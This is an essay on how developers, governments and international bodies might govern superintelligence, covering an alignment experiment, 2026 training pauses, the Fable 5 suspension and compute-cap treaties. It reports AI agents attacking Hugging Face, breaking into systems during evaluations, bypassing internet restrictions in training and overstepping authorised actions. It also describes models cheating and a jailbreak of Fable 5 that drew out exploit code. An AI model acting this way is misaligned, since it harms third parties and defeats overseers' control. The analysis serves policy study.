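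The experiment closest to the long-term plan had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Its best solution used only about 2,400 training examples, while two published training recipes for open models use roughly 300,000 and 1.4 million comparisons. If fixes need this little data, careless rivals are more likely to adopt them.

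The comparison with the released model probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because Sonnet 5 worked to improve its score on the same kind of audit that supplied the final result. More importantly, Sonnet 5 is only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Success across such a small gap is weak evidence about a system far more capable than its supervisors.

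Developers could try to cross the larger gap in small steps, with each model aligning the next. Mowshowitz objects in *The Curve Bends You* that mistakes would grow as each system passed them on, and that alignment is among the hardest tasks to give an AI, even if the AI means well. The study can't settle this because it covers only one step.

It also starts from failures that people had already identified and built tests for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents nothing to improve. Harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The researchers did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This is a serious gap because developers train their most capable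 models this way.

Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company later admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of such severe misalignment.

The study also weakens the claim that only developers can do this research. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour cost at most $960, not counting the chips. The small models are open, and Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents, so a university could do similar work. But a university could not have repeated the experiment on the early version of Opus 4.8, because that model was unreleased. Developers have the most control over research on their newest models, where dangerous abilities would probably appear first.

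### What the developers' own researchers say

On 9 September 2026, hours after a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* in Attack of the Fanboy. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, said that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Common Dreams.

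Paul Christiano is similarly pessimistic about the methods available now. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train models, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in November, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. (He was speaking for himself rather than for the foundation.)

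Technical work could still help. If nobody has a plan for making superintelligence safe, that is a good reason for more researchers to look for one, and many of them will need access to frontier models. But it is also a strong reason to doubt that developers can be left to finish the job on their present schedule.

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same will be true of superintelligence. This criticism seems fair, since the best evidence for Amodei's view comes from systems that people can still test and correct.

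If alignment takes longer than competition allows, anyone who can provide more time can influence the risk. Developers can provide some of that time themselves by slowing down.

### The pauses of 2026

Despite the weakened pledges, both OpenAI and Anthropic held work back in 2026.

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The previous month, OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments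 for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training across its top AI models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It later shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

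Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes this delay and an earlier one, when Anthropic held back its model Mythos.

| Developer | What it held back | How long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June | Part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei |
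| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for deployment | Two weeks in August; longer for the largest run | No figure |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks, to late August | No figure |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September; no end date given | "Real competitive cost", with no figure |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | No figure |
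| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No figure; investors warned of slower gains |

So companies sometimes slow down even when their rivals don't, contrary to the simplest version of the race story. The pauses may also have cost them little money. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its pretraining delay became news, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

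The same blogger points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin, so outsiders can't directly verify this voluntary pause. He still believes it was real, partly because Anthropic also mentioned it in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law.

The pauses were also short. Most lasted weeks, and the longest with a known end lasted about four months. That is less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk if it came before models reach critical levels of capability. OpenAI paused training only after something had gone wrong.

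Holding back a release also reduces risk less than holding back research. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was testing. A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days before doing so with each new frontier model, but it exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety work.

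### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's limits

In his September essay, Amodei tries to get more time than one company can provide. He gives two reasons for slowing down: the recent acceleration in AI progress, and the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks a more capable group of agents could have turned into a catastrophe. In 2023 he considered a pause pointless because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but he now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

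Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would first embed outside evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In his November essay, Amodei calls a full stop to training both infeasible and undesirable.

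Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay "points to the right path forward". Common Dreams adds that other chief executives were less supportive. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected a slowdown, and President Xi Jinping of China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

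Agreement among chief executives was therefore not enough. Amodei had anticipated part of the problem when he wrote that some kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obstacle is probably competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree to.

Amodei does think developers can influence one another without an agreement. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, publishes its methods, and attracts staff and customers who care about safety. Other companies then copy the practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take an interest in it.

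One careful developer could plausibly improve the others this way, which helps with adoption. But the method depends on job candidates, customers and journalists, none of whom do the technical work. Amodei also concedes that it works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. If even the best company's safeguards are inadequate for superintelligence, as Mowshowitz believes, every developer could copy them and people would still be in danger.

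On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that they built on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared thresholds. The first would concern monitorability, or whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

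OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N words or word-fragments, and the model gave the ones that actually appeared probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N. The perplexity is then:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5, so lower numbers are better. OpenAI has begun to publish its progress on this measure.

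Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number, but it varies with the text and with how each model splits words into fragments, so developers would need a common test. It is also a poor guide to what a model will do with its knowledge. Two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in how often they deceive people, or in how well they can carry out a cyberattack after further training.

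In the statement, OpenAI, which has invested heavily in alignment, concedes that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. It also complains that it must make serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Technical work can't supply that knowledge unless rivals share it or somebody inspects them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had already called in June for an international body that could slow AI development.

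The leaders of both companies, then, think technical work is necessary, but they don't think developers can make superintelligence safe by that work alone. They ask governments or competitors for the conditions they need to finish it.

### Whose aims?

Even if technical work made a superintelligence do exactly what its developer intends, people would still have to decide which harms matter and which values AI should serve. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should make those decisions.

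Defenders of technical work can reply that control has to come first. If nobody can steer a superintelligence, no parliament or public vote can decide what it is for. Alignment research at least makes that decision possible, and researchers don't have to make it themselves.

This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't show that the research is enough, because an obedient system could still serve a would-be dictator. Developers could reduce this danger by training their systems to refuse to help anyone seize power. The public would still have to trust that a company had done so and had made no exception for itself.

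Developers disagree about how much authority superintelligent systems should have. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an Axios report that executives elsewhere are attacking what they describe as a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to such systems. Leike rejects that view. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control, with AI systems monitoring other AI systems on their behalf. Altman says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but OpenAI doesn't say in its statement how society would decide. Two companies with equally good alignment methods could give their systems very different amounts of authority over people, and alignment research would not show which company had chosen rightly.

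## What can national governments make developers do?

If companies disagree about how much authority to give a superintelligence, a government can decide for every developer on its territory. It can order a company to stop, and fine or prosecute it for refusing. People who think governments are the decisive actor base their argument on this power. They can cite a recent example from 12 June 2026, when a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer in the world.

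### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both were the same underlying system, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

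The government responded with export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

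Officials restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. The government therefore got much more than one fix, although some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing.

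It is doubtful that the flaw justified the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later found that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account warrants some caution. If it is right, though, the government recalled a model used by hundreds of millions of people over something other models could also do. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese developer that the Commerce Department has no power to order around.

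Like withholding a release, the order did more to prevent public misuse than to prevent loss of control inside the laboratory, because Anthropic's American staff could still use the models and train new ones.

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". A request like this puts more pressure on a developer once a competitor has received an order.

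### Voluntary review and the White House accord

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that explicitly avoided licensing. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and the order's section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance clearance.

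A rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed version.

So the administration disclaimed licensing and then, within two weeks, used export controls to much the same effect. Officials could stop a release, but developers had no published rules for when that would happen. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The voluntary process isn't transparent either. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of policy advocates, urged Trump to publish the confidential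 framework for that process.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Under the accord, each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The government appoints no auditor and sets no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

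The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire auditors and form the internal teams by the end of the year (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

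These dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. The accord doesn't penalize broken promises, although a company that misleads the public about its safety practices might face action under consumer protection law. Since the companies choose their own auditors and write the standards together, the accord probably won't make any company do something that company strongly opposes.

### Licensing and disclosure laws

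China comes closest to licensing AI models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service can influence public opinion. Hundreds of services have done so. This is good evidence that a state can make developers seek approval before release, but the Chinese rules focus heavily on political content, so a model that meets them can still be dangerous.

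The European Union has wider formal powers over safety. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

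It is unclear whether the Commission has used any of these powers. By December it had held them for only four months, and it can ask for documents without announcing that it has. But the law affected developers before anybody could enforce it. OpenAI and others wrote safety frameworks that cover its requirements.

The Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market. It may not cover a dangerous model that a developer keeps for its own use, which is a large gap if loss of control is the main worry.

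New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal. The maximum fines also fell, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are trivial to a frontier developer, so the law's influence will come mostly from the disclosures it requires.

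Even that may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order can't repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, in an election where AI mattered to many voters. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a federal bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI to build its successors. These requirements address the danger more directly than most existing law does, but the bill is still a draft.

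### Liability and procurement

Liability law lets people claim damages from a company that has harmed them. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. That November the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lawsuit was probably only part of the reason, since legislators were also pressing the company. It agreed to settle the case in January 2026.

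Liability gives developers too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $5 billion. Its financial incentive to prevent the damage is therefore at most a twentieth of what it would be if it could pay in full.

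A government can also set conditions as a customer. In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A government could require safety testing in the same way. However, a developer can make a special version for the government and sell a different one to everyone else, or refuse the government's business. Anthropic and federal officials have disagreed over military uses of AI, as Jacobs notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. A department that can't get the terms it wants may find a less scrupulous supplier.

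### Chips, energy and the smaller states

Few countries have a frontier developer, but several have companies that frontier developers depend on. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can carry out certain steps in making them.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Making the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
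| Supplying chemicals and other equipment | Tokyo Electron, JSR and others | Japan, with rivals elsewhere |
| Manufacturing the most advanced chips | TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with light of a very short wavelength. A competitor would need many years to catch up. The government of the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people, has slowed AI development in China by never letting ASML send one of these machines there. Chinese manufacturers therefore make their best chips on older machines, at greater cost and with more defects.

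But the Netherlands acted under American pressure, and ASML's machines contain American parts, over which the US government claims control. Small states also depend on larger ones for their defence. The Dutch government would have to be very bold to refuse machines to TSMC until American developers met a safety standard. A refusal would also take effect slowly, because the chips already in data centres would keep running.

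So far, governments have used this lever for security and trade. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect technology supply chains. The partners include Japan and South Korea, but VOA (2026) does not list the Netherlands or Taiwan. The signatories agreed to work together against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of AI technology, and to protect private investment. None of the aims that VOA reports concerns how carefully developers train their models. The signatories promised to keep the supply secure, which if anything helps their developers go faster.

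The United States likewise restricts chip sales to hold back a rival, China, and doesn't ration chips at home. It has applied those restrictions inconsistently. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

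Chinese developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres until the department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November. Congress is considering a permanent ban on both the sales and the remote access.

Governments control electricity and building permits too. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much power, and resumed on stricter terms in 2022. Much of the construction moved a few miles away, to Johor in Malaysia.

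### Emergency powers

In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers report on very large training runs, including the results of safety tests. This gave officials information that companies might otherwise have withheld, but the requirement rested on an executive order, which Donald Trump revoked 15 months later.

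Taking over a company is harder. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June, because Congress had given him no such power. A president would have a much stronger case for taking over an AI laboratory if a statute authorized it. Even without one, the president might make a lot of progress with a takeover before a court ruled, given how fast the companies complied in 2026.

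### What officials know and whom they hear from

All these powers depend on officials recognising danger in time. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who assume the companies have AI under control and technologists who assume regulation will fix the problem. Its claim that no government had mounted a serious response was fair when it was written in 2025. Governments have done much more since, but they still rely heavily on the companies. The government acted on Fable 5 because of research at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic's staff will help government evaluators test its next models.

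Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of his Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Intelligence agencies may be able to learn a good deal about foreign projects, but they can't determine whether an American model is deceiving its testers without the developer's data and people who know how to interpret it.

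Companies also use their access to officials to shape policy. The cut from 90 days to 30 is weak evidence of this, because the government may have had its own reasons. Nvidia's dealings with the Commerce Department are stronger evidence. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after a scandal had drawn attention to the company.

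Lobbying is a reason to doubt that governments will use their powers well, but it doesn't show that those powers are weak. Nvidia's lawyers would have had no reason to call a department that couldn't harm the company. Rivalry between countries is a more serious problem, because a government that believes it is in a race will hesitate to slow its own companies and will judge a safety rule partly by how much it would set them back. It can't solve this problem alone, but it could do so through an agreement with its rivals, such as one reached in the US–China talks now under way.

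Governments therefore differ widely in their power over developers. The US government can stop any developer in the United States, and the Chinese government can do the same in China. The European Union can close a large market, while the Netherlands and Taiwan can deny future projects chips. Most other states can do very little to a frontier developer on their own. Even the US government can mainly just stop things, because developers still do the technical work.

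### Should a government build it?

A government could try to avoid depending on companies by developing AI itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. The closest US programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched a year later. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Department of Energy is to build a platform that joins its supercomputers and scientific data and uses AI to run experiments. The mission is meant to advance science and does not take over the AI industry. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, attended its first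 official meeting.

A single national project would have advantages. Its managers would have no shareholders or domestic competitors, so they would be freer to wait for safety work. They could guard the models as a state guards nuclear secrets. Elected politicians would be accountable for decisions that company boards now make.

It is less certain whether merging developers would slow the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 2 and everyone's capability public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster. If a government merges four of them, leaving one foreign rival, the chance falls to 23%. But two states may well be more hostile to each other than five companies. If enmity rises to 1, the chance after the merger is 42%, only three percentage points below where it started.

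State projects can be reckless, too. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government didn't admit the truth until 1992. A private laboratory can also hide an accident, but it has less power than a government to silence doctors.

The most serious objection to centralising AI development under a government is that a government with sole control of superintelligence might never have to give up power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Obedient AI systems could replace many of them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that centralising would be a mistake, mainly for this reason. Several companies can at least limit one another's power, and a government that doesn't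 own them can act as a further check.

Defenders of a state project can answer that private control may also leave one person in command, a chief executive whom voters cannot remove. They can propose safeguards, such as oversight by courts and opposition parties, or models trained to refuse unlawful orders. These would help, but the people running the project would have much control over whether the safeguards worked. The secrecy that protects the models from theft would also make it harder for a legislature to find out if they were failing.

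## Is a global authority necessary, and could it work?

The main reason people want a global authority is that a national project, however careful, can't control what other countries build. Scientists and philosophers called for such an authority after the first nuclear weapons, and governments have since tried weaker versions.

### World government and the Baruch Plan

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that science was destabilising society, and that people faced appalling suffering unless they met four conditions. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists them: a world government with a monopoly on military force, enough economic equality to end envy, low birth rates everywhere, and scope for individual initiative. Russell expected the other three to build on world government.

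In June 1946 the United States proposed something weaker than this but stronger than any inspectorate that exists today. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. It would inspect all countries, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

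The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the Americans destroying their bombs first. It was already working on its own bomb and expected America's allies to dominate the authority. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviets. They tested their first bomb in August 1949.

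Each side refused to be the vulnerable one during the transition. A treaty on superintelligence would be easier to start, because nobody has a superintelligence to give up and all developers could stop at once. But the country that is ahead would still lose its lead.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom gave the modern version of Russell's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful but not catastrophic). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one mainly by luck.

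His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

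- States can't watch and intercept people well enough to stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. The last column of the table gives one way in which superintelligence could fit each.

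| Type | What goes wrong | How superintelligence could fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0: "surprising strangelets" | A technology has a hidden danger, so people cause devastation by accident | A developer trains a system that it wrongly believes is safe |
| 1: "easy nukes" | Small groups can cause devastation cheaply | Anyone with a few chips can build one |
| 2a: "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | States take extreme risks to get there first |
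| 2b: "worse global warming" | Many actors each do slight harm, which adds up to devastation | Thousands of organisations hand their decisions to AI |

Global governance mainly addresses types 2a and 2b. Type 1 requires policing thorough enough to stop almost every attempt. To show what that might take, Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI and human officers checked the recordings.

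Bostrom had serious reservations about this remedy. Surveillance on that scale could keep a despot in power, and he conceded, as Sundaram notes, that his solution might not be desirable all things considered. He also claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that he had proved it.

For superintelligence, a lot depends on the difference between types 1 and 2a. As long as training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, an authority could monitor the data centres and leave nearly everyone else alone. If training took only a few chips, the authority would have to monitor everyone.

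### An inspectorate or a ban

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. For any project above a threshold of capability or compute, this authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict their deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. They also suggested that developers could coordinate by agreeing to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

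OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" proposes an international inspectorate rather than a ban, partly because stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an inspectorate would need much of the same surveillance to find projects that never registered. But a ban would give developers more reason to hide, since they couldn't get permission by being careful.

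The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a ban. Four of its researchers have written the most detailed draft treaty: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. (An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.)

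The Scher draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would rule out new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), though people could keep using these and other existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system.

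An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement. If a state outside it tried to build superintelligence, members would start with export controls, diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The halt could last decades. Members might lift it once alignment research had a record of success over many years and experts agreed that its methods would work on a superintelligence.

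### Checking chips and data centres

Neither government would take the other's word that it had stopped. Scher and colleagues therefore want verification in several steps.

The coalition's police and intelligence agencies would first find existing AI chips by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, power consumption data, tips from whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would also track each new chip from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later reduce the number of visits.

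This is more practical than it may sound, because the supply chain is narrow and large data centres are hard to hide. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to map the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

But a satellite image can't show what the chips inside a building are computing, or whether someone has moved a few thousand of them to an ordinary warehouse. The supply chain also may not stay narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few American chips while they build their own supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks the companies are probably many years behind. If they catch up, the coalition could not track their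 chips without China's full cooperation. American export controls, which slow Chinese developers now, also give China a reason to build chip factories that would make a later treaty harder to verify.

Inspectors are also more likely to find a secret project the longer it takes. If they had a 30% chance each year of finding a project that took four years, they would have about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7^4) of finding it before it was finished.

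### How better algorithms erode compute limits

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get half of that in practice. Sixteen of them would then take about four years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit:

10^24 / (16 × 5 × 10^14) ≈ 1.25 × 10^8 seconds

So a group that kept 16 unmonitored chips would need about four years to break the rule. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today would need 1/27 as much compute, and the 16 chips could train it in about eight weeks. To keep the training time at four years, the authority would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about one within two and a half years. Soon after that, it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and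 colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

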